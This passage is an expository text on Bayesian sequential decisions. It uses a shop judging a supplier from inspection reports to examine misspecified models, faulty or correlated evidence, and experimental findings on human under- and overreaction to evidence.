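The log-odds drift towards whichever hypothesis has the smaller divergence from the truth. The second term is zero if the shop's description of bad suppliers is exactly right. Any error in that description makes the term positive and reduces the average.

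Suppose the shop assumes that bad suppliers fail 60% of inspections, but the true figure is lower. It still switches when failures outnumber passes by four.

| True failure rate of bad suppliers | Average nats per report | Chance of ever switching | Average reports before a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.081 | 100% | 20 |
| 55% | 0.041 | 100% | 40 |
| 52% | 0.016 | 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 100% | infinite |
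| 48% | −0.016 | 73% | 100, if it switches |
| 45% | −0.041 | 45% | 40, if it switches |

At a failure rate of 52%, the average surplus per report falls from 0.2 to 0.04, so the average number of reports needed rises from 20 to 100, with a standard deviation of 250. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because a supplier that fails 52% of inspections is harder to tell from a good one. A shop that knew the true rate would need between 51 and 60 reports on average, so the mistake adds at least 40.

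At a 48% fail rate, the log-odds drift away from the point at which the shop switches. Fails can still outnumber passes by four by chance, with probability (0.48/0.52)⁴, or 73%, and make the shop switch, but it will eventually switch back and become ever more certain that the supplier is good. If the shop had used the correct rate, it would have been certain to switch eventually, after 115 to 129 reports on average.

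Overstating the difference between suppliers is much more dangerous than understating it. Suppose bad suppliers fail 60% of inspections, but the shop assumes 80%. A pass divides the odds that a supplier is bad by 3, while a fail only doubles them, so the log-odds drift towards "good" for any supplier that fails less than 61% of the time, including the bad ones. If the shop assumed 50% instead, it would leave a bad supplier after 25 to 28 reports on average. When in doubt, the shop should assume the smallest difference that would matter to it.

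A mistake about good suppliers' failure rate mainly causes false switches. If good suppliers really fail 45% of inspections instead of the assumed 40%, the chance that the shop ever leaves one rises from 20% to 45%. If they fail half or more, the shop is certain to leave eventually.

The shop can detect errors like these by comparing the number of fails with the number expected under each hypothesis. After 400 reports, a supplier that fails 52% of inspections will have failed about 208. A bad supplier should have failed about 240 and a good one about 160, with a standard deviation of 10 in each case, so neither hypothesis fits. Yet the surplus of 16 fails over passes gives odds of 73 to 1, which makes the shop almost 99% sure that the supplier is bad. The odds compare the two hypotheses only with each other, so they can be extreme even when both are wrong. The check also needs many reports.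 After 100, when a shop would on average just be switching its decision, 52 fails are only 1.6 standard deviations below the number expected from a bad supplier.

### Where beliefs settle when no hypothesis is true

If an agent's model is correct, its posterior distribution closes in on the true value in the long run. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that if the model is wrong, the posterior ends up confined to a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set may contain several values, and the posterior may never settle on any distribution over them.

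Later work describes that set using Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* explains that the posterior gathers near the possibilities allowed by the prior that have the smallest divergence from the truth. A supplier that fails 52% of inspections is closer to "bad", so the shop's probability of "bad" tends to 1. A supplier that fails exactly half is equally close to both, which is why the odds never settle.

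The closest hypothesis can also depend on the agent's actions, because different actions may produce different data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) therefore weights the divergence by how often the agent has taken each action. If those frequencies keep changing, the hypothesis that fits best can change too.

One remedy is to add the missing hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the explicit ones is true. The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so people may disagree about how probable it makes the evidence. When someone thinks of a new explicit hypothesis, its prior probability is taken from the catch-all's. A shop that found 208 fails in 400 reports could add "mediocre" this way and redo the calculation with the same reports.

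### An inspector who always says "fail"

The errors so far concern how often suppliers fail. Another kind concerns the inspector. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the inspector fails every supplier, perhaps because of a faulty gauge, and that otherwise the reports behave as before. After *n* fails in a row, the likelihood ratio for "bad" is

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4ⁿ)

| Fails in a row | Likelihood ratio with a sound inspector | With a 5% chance of a faulty one |
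|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 1.11 |

The ratio peaks at 2.33 after four fails and then declines towards 1. It never reaches 4.5, so no unbroken run of fails should make the shop switch. A long run is unlikely even from a bad supplier, but a faulty inspector always produces one, so the longer the run, the more likely the reports are uninformative about the supplier.

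Five fails and one pass, however, give a ratio of 5.06, and the shop should switch. The pass proves that the inspector is not faulty, so the fails count fully as evidence against the supplier. If the pass comes last, it raises the ratio from 2.07 to 5.06 and makes the shop switch, even though a pass would normally favor the supplier. After five fails, the chance that the inspector is faulty is 84% if the supplier is good but only 40% if the supplier is bad, so a pass is 2.4 times as probable from a bad supplier.

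When the inspector is sound and the supplier is bad, a shop that allows for a faulty inspector can no longer switch after four straight fails. It has to wait for a pass, but this raises the average number of reports it needs only from 20 to 20.6. A shop that ignores the possibility takes a larger risk, because if its inspector is faulty, it will leave a good supplier after four reports and never go back.

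Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse several cases of this kind. In one, archaeologists test whether a Roman pot found in Britain was made there or in Italy. A positive result indicates British clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots come from workshops whose methods produce a positive result 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Starting from even odds, the probability of a British origin peaks at about 95% after five positive tests in a row. Further positives lower it towards 50%, because they make it more likely that the pot came from one of those workshops. If the test were even slightly accurate on those workshops' pots, the probability would fall and then rise towards certainty as the weaker evidence accumulated.

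Another case is a police line-up, where Gunn and colleagues assume, based on published experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt then never reaches 95%, no matter how many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues suspect that more than 1% of real line-ups are biased.

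They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant was acquitted if every judge voted for death. An ordinary capital case had 23 judges, and in the line-up model 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above chance. The Talmud gives a different reason: the court must postpone sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

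Even a very small chance that the inspector is faulty can stop the shop from switching. An unbroken run of fails, however long, can make the shop switch only if that chance is below about 0.9%. Four fails are enough only if it is below 0.4%.

### Measurements that share part of their error

A faulty inspector ruins all of the evidence or none of it. More often, observations share some of their error. Suppose the shop weighs its bags of coffee on a scale that reads every bag too heavy or too light by the same unknown amount. The readings are then correlated even when the shop knows what kind of supplier it has. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. If each has variance *v*, the average of *n* readings has variance

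v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of *m* independent readings would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent readings that the correlated ones are worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this formula to a 1985 analysis of dependent experts. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

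For normally distributed measurements, *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science done with generative AI, shows that the expected log-likelihood ratio is also proportional to *m*, not *n*. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 trials and 1,000 trials are both worth about ten independent ones.

The simple formula gave 12 bags for independent readings that each provide 0.125 nats. The next table shows how many bags it takes for the expected evidence to reach 1.504 nats.

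| Correlation between readings | Most independent bags the evidence can be worth | Bags needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 12 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 29 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | about 300 |
| 0.1 | 10 | never |

With a correlation of 0.1, the expected evidence from a bad supplier levels off at 1.25 nats. By weighing thousands of bags, the shop would learn exactly what the scale reads on average, but not how far off the scale is. Even then, the shop would have only a 44% chance of being past its threshold.

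A shop that ignored the shared error would become certain of one answer or the other as it added evidence. A bad supplier's bags are 10 grams light, so the shop would settle on "good" if the scale read more than 5 grams heavy. With a correlation of 0.1, the scale's error has a standard deviation of 6.3 grams, so the chance of this is 21%.

The correction is simple if the shop knows the correlation. *Tell Me Why* (2025), a paper on how experts should share their reasoning, gives a rule for n normal signals that all have the same correlation r with each other. The shop adds up the log-likelihood ratios as usual, then divides the total by 1 + (n − 1)r. If 20 bags add up to 3 nats and the correlation is 0.1, the corrected total is 3/2.9, or just over 1 nat. If the correlation is 1, all the bags give the same reading, and it counts only once.

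Estimating *r* is harder. The formula needs the correlation between the sources' errors, which is lower than the correlation between their forecasts because good forecasters also agree by tracking the same truth. Broomell and Budescu report that when 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies the figure was 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling. Putting 0.60 into the formula makes the 13 forecasters worth only 1.6 independent ones, which is probably too pessimistic.

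The formula can also mislead when observations have only two outcomes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy a single vote with probability *r* and otherwise vote independently. Any two votes have correlation *r*, so the formula puts the effective number of voters at 1/*r* at most. Yet the majority's response keeps sharpening as voters are added, because most of the time nobody is copying. Similarly, if an inspector has a 5% chance of copying the first report every time, the formula limits the evidence to the equivalent of 20 independent reports. But once two reports differ, the shop knows that the reports are independent and can count each one in full.

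### Bundling dependent reports

When observations depend on one another in small groups, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises treating each group as a single extended observation. Suppose the inspector writes two reports on each visit. Half the time the second merely repeats the first, and otherwise it is independent. The shop should then work out the probability of each pair:

| Pair of reports | Probability if bad | Probability if good | Likelihood ratio |
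|---|---|---|---|
| Two fails | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.71 |
| One of each | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Two passes | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Two fails multiply the odds by 1.71 instead of 2.25, so the shop needs three more double fails than double passes. A bad supplier produces an average surplus of 0.2 double fails per visit, so this takes 15 visits, or 30 reports. A shop that counted every report separately would switch after 20 reports. It would think the probability that the supplier was bad was 36% when it was really 25%, and its chance of ever leaving a good supplier would be 34% instead of 20%.

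Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, handles dependence by conditioning the weight of each new piece of evidence on all the evidence already used. Anything used a second time then has a weight of zero, because it was already certain. Good's example is a jury that counts the fact that someone is on trial as evidence of guilt. The reasons for the prosecution overlap with the evidence the jury will hear in court, so the jury would be counting the same evidence twice.

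### When the likelihoods are only vague

If the shop can give only a range for a likelihood, it can repeat the calculation at both ends. Suppose it thinks an inspection is right between 55% and 65% of the time, whichever kind of supplier it is. At 65%, a surplus of three fails is enough to switch, and at 55% the shop needs eight. It should therefore stay if the surplus is below three and switch if it is eight or more. In between, the decision depends on the true accuracy, which the shop doesn't know. If that accuracy is 60%, the surplus reaches three after 15 reports on average and eight after 40.

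More reports will settle the matter eventually, because the same records favour "bad" across the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Directional Agreement Condition. Two sets of likelihoods meet it if any record that favours a hypothesis under one also favours it under the other, and if their likelihood ratios are either both close to 1 or both far from it. People whose likelihoods meet the condition may disagree about how strong the evidence is, but enough of it will very probably bring them to the same conclusion.

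Two agents can agree on which hypothesis each report supports and still draw opposite conclusions from all the reports together. Suppose one shop assumes bad suppliers fail 50% of inspections, another assumes 70%, and both assume good suppliers fail 40%. Both treat every fail as evidence for "bad" and every pass as evidence for "good". After 52 fails in 100 reports, the first shop has a likelihood ratio of 17 to 1 in favour of "bad", and the second has 65 to 1 against. If the supplier continues to fail at that rate, the two ratios will move further apart as more reports arrive.

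Good objects to ranges because their ends are arbitrary and less plausible than their middles. He would instead give each weight of evidence a normal distribution, which a person can specify by estimating its quartiles. If the weights are independent, their sum is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Repeated inspections don't meet this condition, because a shop that misjudges the weight of one fail misjudges them all by the same amount. If a fail has a weight of 0.405 nats, give or take 0.1, a surplus of four fails has a weight of 1.62, give or take 0.4. With independent errors, the uncertainty would be 0.2.

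### Checks before trusting a count

Several quick checks can show whether the shop's count deserves any confidence:

1. Recalculate the count at both ends of the plausible range for each rate. If the shop switches at a surplus of four, a bad supplier that fails 65% of inspections takes 13 reports on average, and one that fails 55% takes 40.
2. Count how often one report differs from the next. If the reports are independent, this should happen 48% of the time whether the supplier is good or bad, or about 48 times in 100 reports, with a standard deviation of 5. The inspector who half the time repeats the first report of each visit would produce only about 36 changes.
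3. Compare the first half of the record with the second. In 100 independent reports with a steady failure rate, the numbers of fails in the two halves should seldom differ by more than 10. A larger difference suggests that the supplier or the inspector has changed.
4. Send the inspector to a supplier that the shop knows is good. A single pass rules out an inspector who fails everyone, and a sound inspector should give one within two visits on average. Four fails in a row would raise the chance of a faulty inspector from 5% to 67%.
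5. Work out how large a shared error would have to be to reverse the decision. For a shop about to switch after four straight fails, a 0.4% chance of a faulty inspector is enough, so it should wait for a pass or find a second inspector.

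## How the calculation compares with real deciders

Suppose an outsider sees a shop owner leave a supplier when fails lead passes by eight. The calculation gave four, so the owner looks slow. But any one of these differences from the example would also produce a surplus of eight:

| Difference from the example | Required likelihood ratio | Surplus at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's prior for "bad" is 2.5%, not 10% | 19.5 | 8 |
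| Leaving a bad supplier gains 1 and leaving a good one loses 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Changing supplier costs a fee of 1 | 18 | 8 |
| The owner gives each report half its proper weight | 4.5 | 8 |

Only the last of these is a mistake in reasoning, and even that is not a mistake if the owner has grounds to doubt the inspector. Early switches are just as ambiguous, since an owner with a 20% prior would be right to switch at a surplus of two. The number of reports is even less informative than the surplus because it varies so widely by chance.

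Let *c* be the weight the owner gives each report, with 1 for full weight. Apart from rounding, the owner switches when

surplus × c × 0.405 = ln(threshold odds) − ln(prior odds)

One observed surplus can't determine three unknowns. An experimenter can fix two of them by drawing the supplier at random from a known mixture and paying the owner according to a stated table, with no fee for changing. Varying the prior also helps separate the unknowns. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the surplus from 4 to 10 for an owner who gives reports full weight, but from 8 to 20 for one who gives them half weight. A more sceptical owner, who gives reports full weight but starts with about a quarter of the stated odds, goes from 8 to 14.

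Experimenters can also ask for a probability after every report. The first answer gives the prior, the steps between answers give the weight, and the answer at the switch gives the threshold. Economists usually analyse such answers with an equation that David Grether introduced in 1992, adapting one from 1980. It treats each answer as the prior for the next and allows for misuse of that prior as well:

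log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

For a Bayesian, *c* and *d* both equal 1. Many experiments start from even odds, where the last term is zero, so any error must come from *c*.

### Bookbags and poker chips

In the classic experiment, one bag holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, and the subject, who knows what both bags contain, estimates the probability that each bag was the one picked. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments of this type, one with 5 students and two with 48 each. Subjects usually changed their probabilities by less than Bayes' rule requires, a tendency psychologists called conservatism. Conservatism did not depend on the prior or grow with the amount of data, but it was smaller when each chip was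 weaker evidence. Paying subjects for accuracy improved their learning.

Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as a Bayesian would after one. If the shop's owner discounted reports that heavily, *c* would be between 1/2 and 1/5. The surplus needed would rise from 4 to between 8 and 19, and the average wait with a bad supplier would rise from 20 reports to between 40 and 95. The chance of ever leaving a good supplier would also fall, from 20% at a surplus of 4 to 4% at a surplus of 8.

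A fixed discount doesn't describe all the data, though. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third. The median answers hardly changed with the size of the sample:

| Cards drawn | Correct probability of the first deck | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 80% | 68% |
| 8 *a*, 4 *b* | 94% | 70% |
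| 40 *a*, 20 *b* | 99.9999% | 70% |

People seemed to judge by the proportion of *a* cards, when only the surplus matters. Dale Griffin and Tversky found a milder version of this error in 1992, using the same 60% and 40% rates as the shop's inspections. Four observations against one and ten against seven both leave a surplus of three, so from even odds the correct answer is 77% in both cases. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2014) report median answers of 80% for the first and 60% for the second, in the appendix to their model of such errors. An owner who reasoned this way would react properly to an early run of fails but too little to the same surplus in a long record.

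The economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed these experiments in 2019. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) quotes his conclusion that "Underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". When subjects judged a whole sample at once, *c* averaged 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid them for accuracy. When they judged a single observation, it averaged 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. In papers where subjects gave a new probability after each observation, the weighted averages were 0.53 for *c* and 0.88 for *d*, but individual estimates of *c* ranged from 0.25 to 1.23.

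With *c* at 0.53 and the prior used correctly, the shop's owner would wait for a surplus of seven, or 35 reports on average, which is about twice as many as a Bayesian needs. That ratio doesn't hold when *d* is 0.88, because the log-odds then shrink towards zero at every report and the owner gradually forgets that bad suppliers are rare. Ten reports that alternate between pass and fail, starting with a pass, would make this owner switch, while a Bayesian would still be at 10%. But the same shrinkage keeps the owner's probability from ever rising above 86%, even after an endless run of fails, so an owner with a threshold of 90% would never switch.

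### Weak signals and strong ones

In nearly all the older experiments each observation was at least as informative as one of the shop's inspections. Augenblick and colleagues tried weaker ones. They showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks, chosen with equal probability. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in proportions that gave 16 strengths of evidence from 0.02 to 3 nats. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but they treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and very strong evidence as about two thirds as strong. The curve that best fits the answers is

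perceived weight = 0.88 × (true weight)^0.76

with both weights in nats. It crosses the correct value at an accuracy of 64%. Applying it to every report gives the following waits with a bad supplier:

| Accuracy of inspections | Prior for "bad" | True weight of a fail | Perceived weight | Expected reports, Bayesian | Expected reports, perceived weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 10% | 0.040 | 0.076 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
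| 0.55 | 10% | 0.201 | 0.260 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.405 | 0.443 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 2.197 | 1.601 | 3.75 | 5 |

At an accuracy of 0.51, the owner would need 900 fewer reports, but the chance of ever leaving a good supplier would rise from 22% to 45%. At 0.6, the error is too small to change the surplus. These figures assume that people weigh each report separately. When Augenblick and colleagues showed subjects several cards, the subjects reacted less than they did to one card of the same total strength, so people with a long record of reports could still switch late.

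Augenblick and colleagues suggest this happens because people know which way to move their beliefs but not how far, and so lean towards a middling amount. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 500 people were given priors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and *d* was 0.98. In a third, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to those in the fourth.

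They also tested prices from betting on about 260,000 sporting events and from about 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct likelihoods in these markets, so they used a test that doesn't require them. On average, a Bayesian's beliefs move only as much as they become more certain. If *p* is the probability of an event, the average squared change in *p* must equal the average fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty. For the shop's first report, both are 0.0013. Market prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little near the end. However, prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

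### People who doubt that large samples settle a question

Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to predict coin tosses. The median subject put the chance of getting between 45% and 55% heads at about one in five, whether a fair coin was to be tossed 10, 100 or 1,000 times. That is roughly right for 10 tosses, but with 1,000 tosses a result in that range is almost certain. In *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*, Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2013) turn this finding into a theory of how people learn. The law of large numbers says that the proportion in a large sample settles close to the true rate. The doubter in their model knows the true rate, but believes that each sample has its own rate, drawn at random from a distribution centred on the true one.

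In the shop's case, the doubter thinks that a bad supplier's record will follow some rate around 60%, and a good one's some rate around 40%. After a very long record with 60% fails, the likelihood ratio approaches

(density at 60% if bad) / (density at 60% if good)

For a Bayesian, a good supplier's long record could hardly contain 60% fails, so the ratio grows without limit. For the doubter both densities are positive, and the ratio stops at a finite number. Suppose the rates follow beta distributions, a standard family for proportions, with parameters 6 and 4 for bad suppliers and 4 and 6 for good ones. The likelihood ratio after *f* fails and *p* passes is then

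(f + 5)(f + 4) / [(p + 5)(p + 4)]

| Reports, 60% of them fails | Bayesian's likelihood ratio | Doubter's likelihood ratio | Doubter's probability of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.53 | 14.5% |
| 100 | 3,325 | 2.10 | 18.9% |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁵ | 2.23 | 19.9% |
| no limit | no limit | 2.25 | 20% |

The shop needs a ratio of 4.5 to switch, so on this record the doubter never does. An early streak of fails could still cause a switch, since six in a row give a ratio of 5.5, but a bad supplier has less than a one in three chance of ever producing a record that lopsided. The doubter's prior also keeps mattering, however many observations come in. Starting from 20% instead of 10%, the same person would need a ratio of only 2 and would eventually switch.

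This result depends on how the doubter groups the reports. The model has no bias for a sample of one, so a doubter who updates on each report separately reaches the same beliefs as a Bayesian and switches after 20 reports on average. Only a doubter who treats the whole record as a single sample gets stuck. According to Benjamin's survey, the few experiments on this suggest that people don't pool everything they have seen. The model therefore fits an owner who is handed a file of 1,000 reports better than one who reads them as they arrive.

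In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) tested the underlying belief and paid participants for accuracy. Participants again underestimated how likely large samples were to be close to half heads, but Benjamin and his coauthors warn that the bias may be less stable than earlier studies suggested.

### Paying for observations

A doubter expects to learn little from a large sample, so will pay less for one than a Bayesian would. Benjamin and colleagues also describe a "learning trap". Suppose an owner expects to treat the next report as fresh evidence, but after reading it pools it with all the earlier ones. The owner always expects to be confident enough to decide soon but never is, and so keeps buying reports forever.

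Few experiments let people pay for evidence and decide how much to collect. In one, from the working paper by Augenblick and colleagues, subjects could buy up to three signals of varying strength. They bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have earned them the most. This is what you would expect from their misjudgments of strength, though the paper also reports that they gave too little weight to the number of signals. Because subjects could buy only three signals, the experiment can't show where people would stop in a search with no fixed end, such as the shop's.

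### Monkeys that choose when to answer

Some of the closest laboratory counterparts to the shop's problem use monkeys. The animal looks at the centre of a screen while shapes appear one after another. A computer has picked one of two targets as correct and draws the shapes from that target's distribution, so each shape has a known likelihood ratio. The monkey looks at a target whenever it is ready. (*A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a version with ten shapes, used to train a network.)

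Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015), in *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, showed monkeys a sequence of this kind to test whether the brain adds up log-likelihood ratios until they reach a threshold. Earlier studies had suggested something similar but hadn't tested it directly in units of log-likelihood ratio. More reliable shapes had more influence on both the monkeys' choices and their neural activity, and a threshold on the neural evidence explained what the monkeys chose and when. Kira and colleagues conclude that the mechanism approximates Wald's test. The results support this account of how monkeys decide, but a monkey could decide this way and still set its threshold too high or too low for the rewards on offer.

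The neural half of the claim goes back to earlier experiments in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while researchers recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in eye movements. According to *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, firing rose faster when the motion was clearer and reached a common level just before the monkey looked at its choice. But the experimenters controlled how long the dots stayed on the screen, so nobody knew when the monkey had decided. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* reports activity that tracked the accumulated evidence in recordings from 207 LIP neurons in two monkeys shown a sequence of stimuli.

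Hanks and Summerfield (2017) present two difficulties. A smooth rise in the average may hide sudden steps on individual trials, because steps at random times average out to a ramp. Also, when researchers temporarily silenced LIP on one side of the brain, the monkeys' choices in a motion task hardly changed, so LIP may reflect a running total that other parts of the brain compute. This second finding mainly raises doubt about where the adding up happens, since the monkeys' choices and timing are separate evidence that it does happen.

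### A test that needs only the timing

Outside the laboratory, an observer often doesn't know what evidence a decider saw. Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making*, propose a test that requires only the decisions, their times, and which hypothesis was true in each case. It uses the property that correct and false switches take equally long in the shop example. For an optimal decider who receives evidence continuously,

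P(time | decision, hypothesis 1 true) = P(time | decision, hypothesis 2 true)

If the time of the switch helps to predict which hypothesis is true, the decider has wasted information. Suppose an impatient owner waits for a surplus of four but settles for two after 20 reports. Early switches would be right 36% of the time and late ones only 20%, and the test would detect the difference.

The test would not detect an owner who halves the weight of every report. That owner always switches at a surplus of eight, so correct and false switches still take equally long. The test would also miss a constant delay between deciding and acting, which Dörpinghaus and colleagues use as an example to show that passing doesn't prove a decider is optimal. "Optimal" here means as fast as possible for given error rates, and the test can't show whether those error rates suit the payoffs.

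Even the best rule can fail the test when evidence arrives in lumps, because the timing of the decision can then carry some information, as when an early alarm takes the shop far past its threshold. Dörpinghaus and colleagues demonstrate the test on simulated deciders and suggest applying it to people, to cells developing into one type or another, and to machine-learning systems.

### Whether the experiments measure bad reasoning

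Subjects may not believe the experimenter. Someone who suspects that the bags are not as described should discount the chips, and should discount a large sample most, because any error in the stated rates affects every chip. An owner who doubted the rates in the way the beta distributions above describe would answer 71% for Griffin and Tversky's sample of four against one, and 61% for ten against seven. The real median for ten against seven was close to this, at 60%. But the median for four against one was 80%, above the correct 77%, and distrust can't explain that or why people overreact to a single weak card. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 96% of answers were exactly 50% when both decks had the same composition, so most subjects had evidently taken in the stated numbers.

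Distrust and disbelief in large samples are harder to separate, because their formulas can be identical. Benjamin and colleagues say that their doubter is sure of the true rate and doesn't regard the sample's own rate as a real feature of the coin. An experiment could therefore separate the two by showing people 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a supposedly fair coin and asking how many heads they expect in the next 1,000. A person who distrusts the coin should expect about 600, while the doubter should still expect 500 on average.

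Another objection is that people hold correct beliefs but avoid stating extreme ones. Du Charme (1969) argued for this in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, based on experiments in which answers followed Bayes' rule while the odds were moderate and fell short only as they became extreme. If this fully explains people's caution, the shop's owner would switch on time, because the threshold of 1/3 is far from certainty. Benjamin and colleagues reply that people's bets show the same caution as their stated probabilities, and that a dislike of extreme answers can't explain why people answer two problems differently when the correct answer to both is 77%.

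Whether people overreact or underreact can also depend on the problem and on the question they are asked. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which limited attention leads people to overreact when the environment is complex or the signals are noisy. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) reports that participants given the same information underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when forecasting outcomes. The same reports might therefore make an owner too slow to conclude that a supplier is bad and too quick to expect it to fail its next inspection.
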